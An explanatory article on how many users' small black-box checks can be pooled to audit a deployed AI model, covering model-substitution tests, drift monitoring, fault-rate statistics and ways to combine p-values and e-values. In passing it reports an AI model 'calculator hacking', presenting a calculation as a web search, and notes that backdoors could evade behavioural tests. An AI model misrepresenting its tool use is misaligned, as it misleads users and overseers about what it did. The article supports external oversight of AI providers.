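# Pooling weak evidence from many users to audit a deployed AI model

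## What one user can and cannot show about a model

A deployed AI model is one that a company (the provider) serves to the public through a chat window, an app or a programming interface (API). Auditing it means checking a claim about how it behaves, such as that it is the model the company advertises or that it makes a given kind of mistake no more often than a stated rate. The provider can look at all the traffic, but each user sees only what they typed and what came back. In a pooled audit, many users (the contributors) try to make up for this limited view by each running a few checks. A coordinator, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, collects the outcomes and combines them. A contributor with a handful of checks can usually show almost nothing, so it is not clear in advance that combining the results of seventy contributors would show much.

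A developer can see far more of a model's behaviour than one user can. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million of the company's own ChatGPT conversations, enough to measure bad behaviour that occurs in as few as roughly 1 in 200,000 messages. Such records are private, so outsiders generally cannot use them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, concede in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the most informative evidence is often available only to the labs. As a partial workaround, they reran about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The resulting failure rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average, with much larger errors for tasks in which the model uses tools. That is accurate enough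 to identify which faults are common, but not to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 3% one.

An ordinary user has black-box access, meaning they choose an input and see the output, but not what happens in between. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should get at least this much, partly because the evidence is about the very system being audited, though they grant that it reveals nothing about the developer's intentions. A contributor who runs a black-box check by a set procedure and records the outcome, whatever it is, produces a test result, which is a different kind of evidence from a report that a user sends in after a bad answer.

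### Four claims an audit may test

The first claim is that the served model is not the one the provider declared, or has changed since then. A provider or reseller may sell access to one model and quietly run another, and *KBF* (2026), a proposal for testing resellers, attributes the motive to the price gap between flagship and budget models. Users receive text and sometimes a little metadata, but never the model's weights, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore tests whether the deployed model behaves identically to the declared one. This usually requires a trusted copy of the declared model or an earlier record to compare against. Even then, if a provider swaps in the cheaper model for only some requests, no single response reveals the swap, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out. Honest providers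 also run the same model with different settings, so a difference in the text does not by itself show cheating.

The same claim covers changes in behaviour that occur when nobody has swapped the model. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes: a lower default level of reasoning effort from March 4, a bug from March 26 that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an instruction from April 16 that capped the length of answers. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so from outside they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that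 neither its staff's own use nor its tests initially reproduced the faults. It credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fix possible. A provider can therefore fail to notice a problem even with access to all the traffic. In a statement to Fortune (2026), the company also rejected any suggestion that it had not been transparent, which a user with only a few bad sessions as evidence could neither confirm nor refute.

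The second claim is that a behaviour occurs more often than the provider states. Providers can get this wrong in good faith. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the step as a search ("calculator hacking") 1.7 times per 100,000 turns. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times higher. Even at that rate, a user who takes 20 turns has only a 0.7% chance of encountering the behaviour, and might well not recognise it.

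The third claim is that a model treats some groups differently from others. Cen and Alur express one version as a formula, in which the rates at which a system selects members of two groups may differ by no more than a set margin. Auditors usually estimate such a figure from the answers to a limited number of queries, according to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026). These tests descend from a 2004 experiment, which Cen and Alur use as a template in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*. Two researchers answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks on average than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. No single applicant could have seen that gap, since a person who gets no call doesn't learn who did. A user of a language model can at least send the same request twice with only the name changed,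 but answers vary between runs anyway, so one pair isn't enough to establish a gap. Once a gap is established, vendors may act on it. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), vendors improved their commercial face analysis systems after a public audit identified disparities in them.

The fourth claim is that some rare and harmful behaviour exists. A single user can show this with one authentic example, but cannot show that the behaviour is absent. Twenty clean answers rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 14%, because a fault that common would stay hidden through 20 answers about one time in twenty. Providers face the same limit. According to Sheahan and Carroll, a behaviour must occur in roughly 0.003% of samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000. OpenAI acknowledges that a run of a million conversations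 would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### Twenty queries and what they are worth

The problem is clearest in claims about frequency. Suppose a provider says that a fault such as an invented citation occurs in 2% of answers, but the true rate is 3%. Each contributor sends 20 queries and counts the faults.

If the provider is right, the chance that a contributor sees at least one fault is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If the true rate is 3%, it is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. Those two numbers are uncomfortably close. The full range of outcomes looks like this:

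| Faults in 20 answers | Chance if the rate is 2% | Chance if the rate is 3% | p-value | Likelihood ratio, 3% against 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8% | 54.4% | 100% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 27.2% | 33.6% | 33% | 1.23 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 9.9% | 6.0% | 1.87 |
| 3 or more | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% or less | 2.84 or more |

The claim under test, that the rate is 2% or lower, is the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur liken it to a legal presumption. The auditor presumes that the provider complies until the evidence shows otherwise, so the auditor bears the burden of proof. (A regulator could instead presume noncompliance, and the provider would then have to supply the evidence.) Cen and Alur also warn that a test can reject the null hypothesis with statistical significance but can never confirm it, so a contributor who sees no faults has not shown that the rate is 2% or lower.

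The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a contributor who sees two faults, it is 6.0%, the chance of seeing two or more when the fault rate is exactly 2%. People often misread it as the probability that the provider is telling the truth. An auditor who works at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis only when the p-value is 5% or less, which in this example requires at least three faults. This rule limits the chance of accusing an honest provider to at most 5%.

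Power is the probability that a test detects a real discrepancy. At a true fault rate of 3%, a contributor sees three or more faults 2.1% of the time, so a lone contributor's test has a 2.1% chance of detecting the provider's error.

The likelihood ratio does not use a cut-off. It measures how many times more probable an outcome is at a fault rate of 3% than at 2%. For "at least one fault" in twenty queries, it is 46% over 33%, or about 1.37. For "no faults" it is 0.81. One person's twenty queries will usually only slightly shift the view of somebody who began at even odds between the two rates, to 58% in favour of the higher rate after at least one fault, or to 45% after none.

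A newer measure is the e-value, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines as a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains it as a bet. The auditor pays $1 for a ticket whose payout depends on the data and averages at most $1 if the provider is right. A large payout therefore counts against the provider, and the chance of a payout of $20 or more is at most 1 in 20 if the null hypothesis is true. When the null hypothesis fixes a single rate, such as "exactly 2%", the likelihood ratio is itself an e-value, because multiplying the ratio for each possible count of faults by that count's chance in the 2% column and adding the results gives exactly 1.

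A contributor who sees one fault has an e-value of 1.23, meaning their $1 has become $1.23. To reach $20 alone, they would need eight faults in twenty answers, which at a true rate of 3% happens about six times in a hundred million. A p-value test needs only three faults, so it is the easier route to a rejection for a single fixed batch of data. The advantage of e-values is that they remain reliable when people keep adding data or stop when they like the result. P-values handle that badly, which is one of several complaints that Chugg and colleagues collect against them as measures of evidence. A low e-value does not necessarily favour the provider, because an auditor who bets nothing keeps their $1 whatever the model does.

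### How many queries it would take

One contributor expects 0.4 faults if the rate is 2% and 0.6 if it is 3%. The difference is 0.2, while chance alone scatters the count by about 0.6 either way (one standard deviation), so the signal sits well inside the noise. With more queries the difference grows in proportion to their number and the scatter only with its square root. At some point the first overtakes the second, and the standard formula for comparing a rate with a stated value gives the place:

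n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)]²

The 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, one-sided because only an excess of faults counts against the provider. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%. The two terms in the numerator are 0.2303 and 0.1436. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives 37.39, and squaring that gives 1,398, or about 1,400 queries. That is 70 contributors with 20 queries each. Together they would expect 28 faults if the provider is right and 42 if the rate is 3%, with a standard deviation of five or six.

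The formula approximates a count with a smooth distribution and slightly underestimates the number of queries needed. Under the exact distribution, a coordinator with 1,400 answers must set the threshold at 38 faults to keep the false alarm rate below 5%. This gives a false alarm rate of about 4% and a power of about 76%. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,500 queries, or 75 contributors. The size of the discrepancy affects the number of queries far more than this correction does. If the true rate were 2.5%, the same formula would give about 5,200 queries, or 262 contributors.

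For some claims, it is sensible for one person to send all 1,400 queries. *API-TAIL* puts the API charges for an audit of 200 requests below $0.16, and at that price 1,400 would cost little more than a dollar. Twenty queries per person is a more realistic figure when someone has to read and judge each answer, or when the fault depends on the account, the product or the day, as it did with Claude Code. In those cases, one person's 1,400 queries would test only a small part of the service, though very thoroughly.

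The figure of 70 contributors holds if they all test the same claim about the same system, using the same definition of a fault. Their results must also be independent, meaning that for a given true rate, knowing one contributor's count would not help the coordinator predict another's. Contributors must report honestly what they saw, and every result must be included, even from those who saw no faults. At a true rate of 3%, about 38 of the 70 would see no fault, and the calculation includes their 760 clean answers.

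## Black-box tests that a single user can run

In the last calculation, it took 1,400 queries to establish a small difference in how often a fault occurs. Testing which model an API is serving costs far less, because the tester can choose whatever prompts work best and nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. Researchers have been lowering that cost since 2024, and one person can now run such a test for less than five cents.

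### Comparing two sources of text

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely candidates. A tester therefore has to compare the distribution of answers from each source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) showed how to do this for language models, and most later tests use its set-up.

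The tester first chooses prompts. Gao and colleagues asked the model to continue 25 Wikipedia excerpts in five languages, each 100 characters long. The tester then collects about ten answers per prompt from the API and the same number of reference answers, which come either from a copy of the model run from its published weights or from the API at an earlier time.

Next comes a measure of distance. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. "The bank opened in London" and "The bank opened in Leeds" match at four positions out of five. The tester averages this count over pairs of answers to the same prompt, and computes:

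distance = (average within the reference) + (average within the API) − 2 × (average across the two)

If both sources are the same model, a mixed pair (one reference answer and one API answer) matches about as often as any other pair, so the distance is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two API answers also match at 12, but a mixed pair matches at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

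Two batches of answers from the same model also differ a little by chance. To estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance of 6 or more, the tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two piles, computes the distance between the piles, and repeats this about a thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original distance. If 8 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.008.

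Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models that they had altered themselves, by adding a watermark or by quantizing the model (storing its weights at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run). With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%, but power varied widely. When they compared text character by character, as a tester must if the two models divide text into tokens differently, the test always detected a 4-bit version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. It detected the 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely more than the false alarm rate. It detected fine-tuning (further training on new data) more than half the time after a single pass through a small dataset. This held even when the new data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a tester need not guess what the provider has changed.

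In the summer of 2024 the researchers ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints, each being one provider's service of one model. Nine providers were offering four Llama models, and each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had released. At a 5% false alarm rate, chance would produce one or two such results in 31, so most of the eleven differences are presumably real. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. The test can't show whether a provider changed the model deliberately to save money or set a parameter badly.

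### Cheaper tests and what each one needs

The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* shifts most of the work to the tester's own computer. The tester buys a single answer per prompt from the API and generates many from a local reference model. The reference model then scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens stood. If the API runs the same model, its answer is an ordinary member of the crowd, and its percentile among the reference answers is as likely to be 3 as 50 or 97. Over many prompts the percentiles should therefore spread out evenly. The test measures any bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

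ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest percentile, written as a fraction. If the percentiles were evenly spaced, r₍ᵢ₎ would equal (2i − 1)/(2n), so the sum is larger the further they are from even spacing.

For the same number of API calls, this test had more power than Gao and colleagues' test to detect quantized models, hidden system prompts, fine-tuning and outright replacement. It also works with ordinary user questions, which helps if a provider treats audit queries differently. However, the tester needs a full local copy of the model, with the probabilities it gives to each token, so the test works only for open-weight models and for people with the hardware to run them.

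*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no local copy because it takes more information from the API. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates for each token. These numbers carry far more information than one word, so the researchers send only the letter "x" and request one token in reply. The log-probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because a server processes many users' requests together. The tester therefore averages each candidate's log-probability over several requests, calculates the mean gap between the old and new averages, and compares it with shuffled data as before.

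The researchers compared this method with two others on five small open models. They made 58 altered versions of each model, many of them barely different from the original. They measured each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one (0.5 for random guessing).

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens sent / received per test | Cost of sampling hourly for a year |
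|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 / 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 / 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 / 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the main reason to prefer log-probability tracking to the algebra questions is that it is cheaper. Model equality testing does badly here because the changes are so small. When the researchers deleted some of a model's weights, model equality testing reliably detected the change only once about half of them were gone, while log-probability tracking detected the loss of one in a thousand.

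At that price, one research team could monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. The team counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, but it had no independent record to check them against. It wrote to four of the providers. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 looks harmless, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

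This method works only if the provider returns log-probabilities. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints (23%) that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. Providers can also suddenly restrict access. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

A second paper with the same lead author, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a test that doesn't need log-probabilities. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. The model then always takes its top candidate, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. On a few prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two candidates are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the computation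 decide between them. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change falls to zero on an ordinary prompt and grows without limit on a border input.

To find border inputs, a tester sends very short random prompts three times each and keeps those that draw more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and at every later check collects three more answers per prompt. With only three answers, an unchanged endpoint that picks evenly between two words gives the same word every time in a quarter of checks, which on its own would look as if the endpoint had come to favor that word. To address this, the researchers average over the five prompts and, on live endpoints, count only shifts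 that last at least four days.

In tests on altered copies of nine open models, the method had an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The best competing method that also uses only text cost $67 and had an AUC of 0.88. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. The researchers found border inputs on only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, so the method does not work everywhere. It also cannot detect that a provider served the wrong model from the first day, because the tester's baseline would come from the wrong model too.

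Buyers of resold access need a test that works on the first day. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes one that covers closed models as well as open ones. It relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour from a list, each model has favourites, and these differ from model to model. The tester first asks five such questions 1,000 times each at a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own API, and stores the counts. To audit a reseller, the tester then asks it each question 50 times, for 250 requests in all.

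For each question, a chi-squared test compares the reseller's counts with the stored ones and gives a p-value. The method merges the five p-values so that one strong result can stand out. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give an uninformative 0.5, the merged p-value is 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 current models, with one model advertised and another answering. For each of the four advertised models whose success rates they report, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time with 50 answers per question. Even models from the same family, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, produced clearly different patterns. Across the four advertised models, an audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96 for the stored counts. A group of customers could share the one-time cost, but it is small enough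 for one customer to pay alone. In simulations, the same counts also identified the substitute almost perfectly, and when a reseller swapped half of its traffic, they estimated the swapped share to within about six percentage points.

False accusations are the bigger worry. The researchers kept the advertised model and changed only its settings. When a reseller added an instruction about style or format, such as a request for JSON output, the test flagged a genuine DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time. Milder changes, such as a neutral system prompt, triggered flags in up to 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and more often for some other models. Customers may well have a right to know about such changes, even though the model hasn't been swapped.

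### Testing behaviour instead of identity

All the tests so far react to any difference, harmless or not. Often a user doesn't care whether the weights have changed, only whether the model has become ruder or worse at translation. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test for this directly. Their tester sends each prompt to the old version and the new one, and an automatic scorer rates both answers between 0 and 1, for toxicity say. A small neural network learns from earlier prompts to tell old scores from new ones, and the tester bets on its guesses. The bet starts at $1, and each prompt multiplies it by

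[1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] ÷ e^ε

where φ is the network's output and ε is a tolerance that the tester sets in advance. The null hypothesis is that the versions behave alike to within the tolerance. The stake is an e-value for that hypothesis, and the tester rejects it when the stake reaches $20. With ε at zero and a gap of 0.2 between the two outputs, a prompt raises the stake by 20%, so 17 such wins in a row would be enough. Real runs take longer because wins and losses alternate.

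The researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B to varying degrees and tested for a change in toxicity. Within 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs. Larger differences took fewer prompts to detect, and 100 were nearly always enough to distinguish Llama 3's translations from those of Aya 23, a much better translator. The researchers also trained Llama 3 further on harmless tasks, and every version became somewhat more toxic. The most toxic, which was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately made more permissive. The tolerance was useful here because the test flagged every version when it was strict and ignored the small shifts when it was loose.

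The test needs an automatic scorer, and a good one may not exist for some of the behaviours that matter most, such as deception or invented facts. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test would probably miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

Many testers try a few cases, notice something odd and investigate it, rather than working through a fixed list of prompts. Ordinary p-values aren't valid for this kind of testing, so *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) also uses a bet. The null hypothesis is that the system meets a stated standard in every group of cases above a certain size. The tester may choose each case based on everything seen so far and may stop at any time.

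Suppose the standard is 83% correct answers and the tester suspects that the figure is nearer 60% in one group of cases. Each wrong answer multiplies the tester's stake by 0.40 ÷ 0.17, or 2.35, and each right one by 0.60 ÷ 0.83, or 0.72. If the true figure in that group is 58%, the stake typically passes $20 after about 18 answers. The researchers' experiments gave similar figures. A tester who knew where the fault lay needed 15 to 25 cases, and one who had to search for it needed more. They also audited a system that extracts social details, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category, and the automated tester learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

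Zhou and colleagues' method can also pass a system. It places a second bet against the claim that the tester's strategy will find a fault within an agreed number of cases, and the system passes this particular audit if that bet succeeds. They prove that no valid procedure can issue a pass with meaningful statistical power before those cases are used up. The reliability of a pass depends on the tester's skill. In the experiments, testers who followed a fixed plan often missed a real fault and so passed a faulty system. The experiments also looked only for faults in groups that made up at least 5% of cases, which is far more common than one conversation in 100,000.

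### How much noise a daily test contains

Testing a product on realistic work costs much more per answer, and the tester learns less from each one. MarginLab runs a public tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark and publishes the pass rate. According to a news item, *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate is significant at the 5% level if it reaches 13.8 percentage points over one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points over a week's 350, or 2.3 points over four weeks' 1,400.

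Even these figures overstate the test's sensitivity, because they are thresholds for significance. A real drop of exactly 13.8 points would be significant on only about half of all days. To have an 80% chance of detection on a given day, the drop would have to be about 20 points, which a user would hardly need a statistical test to notice.

A sample of 1,400 queries could separate a 2% fault rate from a 3% one, but the tracker's 1,400 tasks can only detect changes of about 2.3 points or more. This is because the pass rate, judging by the daily threshold, is near one half, where random variation is greatest. Waiting for more data can also hide short faults. If the pass rate fell by 10 points for two days and then recovered, the weekly average would fall by less than 3 points, too little for the tracker to flag. If 28 people each ran the 50 tasks on the same day, they would get a month's precision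 that day, provided their results were independent.

### Where more testers help

Pooling adds little when the claim is about which model an API serves. A customer with access to the official API can check a reseller for a few cents, and anybody can monitor an endpoint for changes at a cost of a few dollars a year. A second tester can check the first one's settings, but seventy testers would mostly confirm what the first had found. The need to cover many endpoints isn't a strong reason for pooling either, since a single team monitored 189.

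These tests need few queries because the tester can choose inputs where the models differ most. A border input is very good at detecting altered weights but useless for measuring how often a model invents a citation. For that, the tester has to use the kind of question that people actually ask, and can't choose inputs to widen the gap between the two rates. Betting doesn't help much. Eighteen answers were enough in the example above because the gap was 25 points, whereas a bet on a 3% fault rate against 2% grows by about 0.2% per answer and typically needs about 1,350 answers to reach $20. That is nearly the same number of answers as before, so checking citations by hand still takes many people and a way to merge their results. E-values make the merging fairly simple.

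Pooling also matters for faults that depend on the account, the product or the day. Most of the identity tests need an API that accepts repeated requests and lets the tester control the settings, which a chat window doesn't offer. Sending the letter "x" to the API would probably have missed the faults in Claude Code, because they were in the product around the model.

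## Combining many weak results into one conclusion

The calculation for 70 contributors assumes that they all report counts of the same kind of fault, and that the coordinator checks the total only once, at the end. Real audits often break one of these assumptions. Statisticians can still combine the results in each case, but some of the best-known methods do very badly with tests as small as 20 queries.

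### Adding up the counts

The simplest method is to pool the raw counts. If contributor j sends nⱼ queries and sees kⱼ faults, the coordinator computes

K = Σ kⱼ and N = Σ nⱼ

and asks how probable K or more faults would be in N answers at a rate of 2%. As long as every answer has the same chance of being faulty, pooling loses nothing, because it doesn't matter who saw which fault.

The assumption of a common rate often fails. Suppose a model makes a fault in 1% of chat answers and 5% of coding answers, and its traffic is three quarters chat and one quarter coding. The overall rate is then 2%, as the provider claims. If half of the contributors are programmers, the pooled rate will be about 3%, and the coordinator will probably accuse an honest provider. Weighting the two groups by their share of the traffic would fix this, but the coordinator can only do so if the provider discloses the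 shares.

Pooling also fails when contributors have run different tests. One may have compared log-probabilities with an earlier record, and another whole answers with those of a reference model. Both tests give evidence about whether the provider has changed the model, but their results have no common unit.

### Combining p-values

P-values put different tests on one scale. If the null hypothesis is true and the outcome of a test can vary continuously, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Fisher's method, from 1932, adds up the logarithms:

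X = −2 Σ ln pⱼ

Each term then follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and a mean of 2. For m independent p-values, the sum X has 2m degrees of freedom. With 70 contributors, if the provider is right, X averages 140 and exceeds 168.6 only 5% of the time.

Stouffer's method, which comes from a study of American soldiers in the Second World War, first turns each p-value into a z-score, the point on the standard bell curve that has a share pⱼ of the curve above it. The coordinator then takes a weighted sum:

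Z = Σ wⱼzⱼ ÷ √(Σ wⱼ²)

If the null hypothesis is true and the results are independent, Z also follows the standard bell curve, so it exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. When contributors test the same claim with different numbers of queries, the best weight for each result is √nⱼ, where nⱼ is that contributor's number of queries. Suppose 50 people send 20 queries each and one person sends 400. Equal weights would waste about a sixth of the 1,400 answers, because the result from 400 queries would count no more than a result from 20.

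Fisher's method is more sensitive to a single very small p-value, while Stouffer's is more sensitive to many moderately small ones. If two contributors have p-values of 0.0001 and 0.9, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.0009 and Stouffer's gives 0.04. If both have 0.05, Fisher's gives 0.017 and Stouffer's gives 0.010. The difference is much larger when many people have slightly suspicious results. Seventy p-values of exactly 0.3 give a combined p-value of 0.05 by Fisher's method and about 0.000006 by Stouffer's. Vuursteen, van der Vaart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* that no way of combining p-values is the most powerful against every alternative, so the choice should depend on what the coordinator expects to find. Stouffer's method is better suited to a fault that affects everybody a little.

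Both methods work poorly when each test has only a few possible outcomes. A contributor who sees no faults in 20 answers has a p-value of 1, and at a 2% fault rate that happens two times in three. The p-values are therefore far from evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the provider is right, a term in Fisher's sum averages 0.97 instead of 2, and if the true rate is 3%, it averages 1.52. With 70 contributors the sum would average 106 at a 3% fault rate, far below the cut-off of 168.6, and the coordinator would detect the discrepancy much less than 1% of the time. If the coordinator instead added up the fault counts from the same 1,400 answers, the detection rate would be 76%.

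The problem is worse with Stouffer's method, because a p-value of 1 corresponds to a z-score of minus infinity, so a single contributor who found no faults cancels everyone else's evidence. A common fix is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed outcome. This keeps the z-scores finite but no longer guarantees the false alarm rate, which in this example rises from 5% to about 7%.

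A better remedy for Fisher's method is to replace the chi-squared table with a simulation, in which the coordinator repeatedly simulates 70 contributors at a 2% fault rate to see how large the sum gets. The 5% cut-off falls from 168.6 to about 92, and the power rises to roughly 77%, as good as adding up the counts. For Stouffer's method, contributors can compute the z-score directly from the count by subtracting the number of faults expected at 2% and dividing by the standard deviation. With weights of √nⱼ, Z is then exactly the z-score of the pooled count.

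Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value. It suits a fault that strongly affects a few users, as does a later refinement called higher criticism. Tippett's method is a poor choice for a small difference that affects everybody. With 70 contributors, it would detect the difference only if someone saw at least four faults in 20 answers, which happens in only 17% of audits when the true rate is 3%.

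### Multiplying likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio takes a result with no faults in its stride. In the example, each faulty answer is 1.5 times as probable at a 3% fault rate as at 2%, and each clean answer is 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.99, times as probable. The coordinator multiplies all these factors together:

likelihood ratio = 1.5ᴷ × (0.97 ÷ 0.98)ᴺ⁻ᴷ

Only the totals K and N matter, so this uses the same information as the pooled count. Both assume independent answers and a common fault rate.

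Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes it possible to work out how fast the evidence grows. If the true rate is 3%, each query adds on average

0.03 × ln 1.5 + 0.97 × ln(0.97 ÷ 0.98) = 0.0122 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.0022

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A contributor with 20 queries adds about 0.044. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so it takes about 68 contributors to bring the expected log evidence up to that level.

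This is an average, and individual audits vary widely around it. After 68 contributors, the likelihood ratio would be between about 1.5 and 280 in roughly two-thirds of audits. A person's conclusion from a ratio of 20 also depends on how likely they thought the higher rate was beforehand. Someone who gave the two rates even odds would end up 95% sure of the higher one, while someone who gave the higher rate a 1% chance would end up at 17%.

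The method requires the coordinator to specify an exact alternative, here 3%, and an exact null hypothesis. "Faults are equally common for two groups of users" isn't exact, because it doesn't specify how common they are. A Bayesian analyst would average over plausible rates and obtain a ratio called a Bayes factor. As Ramdas and Wang explain, the Bayes factor averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis if the true rate is drawn from the analyst's list of plausible rates, and many people see no reason to assume that. Without that assumption, a large Bayes factor may persuade the analyst without limiting the risk of a false accusation.

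### Multiplying e-values

E-values limit that risk. If the contributors' results are independent, then the product of their e-values

E = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₘ

is itself an e-value, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 if the provider is right. In betting terms, each contributor stakes everything that the previous one won. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, show that when every e-value is at least 1, no other valid way of merging independent e-values gives a larger result.

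In the fault-rate example, the likelihood ratio is an e-value for "2% or lower" as well as for "exactly 2%", because the faults that raise the ratio are rarer at lower rates. The figure of 68 contributors therefore applies to the e-value too. By a rule of thumb that Vovk and Wang take from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, an e-value between 10 and about 32 is strong evidence, and one above 100 is decisive.

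E-values also let the coordinator merge different kinds of test, as p-values do. A contributor who has only a p-value can convert it, for example with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

for any κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = ½ this gives 1 ÷ (2√p), so a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50. The conversion is hopeless for batches of 20 queries. Every contributor who saw no faults would halve the stake, and even at a true rate of 3% the stake would typically shrink by about a quarter with each contributor. No other κ makes it grow. Contributors should therefore send the count itself, or a likelihood ratio computed from it.

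The worst mistake with e-values is to bet on the wrong effect. If the true fault rate is 3% but the coordinator bets on 4%, the log evidence grows so slowly that reaching an e-value of 20 takes about 189 contributors. With a bet on 5%, the log evidence falls on average, even though the provider is exceeding its stated rate. Betting too low does less harm, since a bet on 2.5% needs about 86 contributors. A cautious coordinator can split the first dollar equally between bets on 2.5%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The total is always at least a quarter of what the best of the four bets would have earned with the whole dollar, and making up that factor of four takes at most about 31 more contributors.

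### Audits with no fixed end

Volunteers usually join over time, so the coordinator may want to stop when the results look conclusive or recruit more people when they look promising. Ordinary p-values aren't valid when results are checked repeatedly like this, because each extra look is another opportunity for the p-value to fall below 5% by chance. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a medical trial with 20 interim looks. Checking an ordinary p-value or an uncorrected Bayesian probability at each look gave false alarm rates of 13 to 15%, against a target of 2.5%.

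For e-values, a result from 1939 called Ville's inequality removes the problem. If Eₜ is the product after t contributors and the null hypothesis is true, then

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

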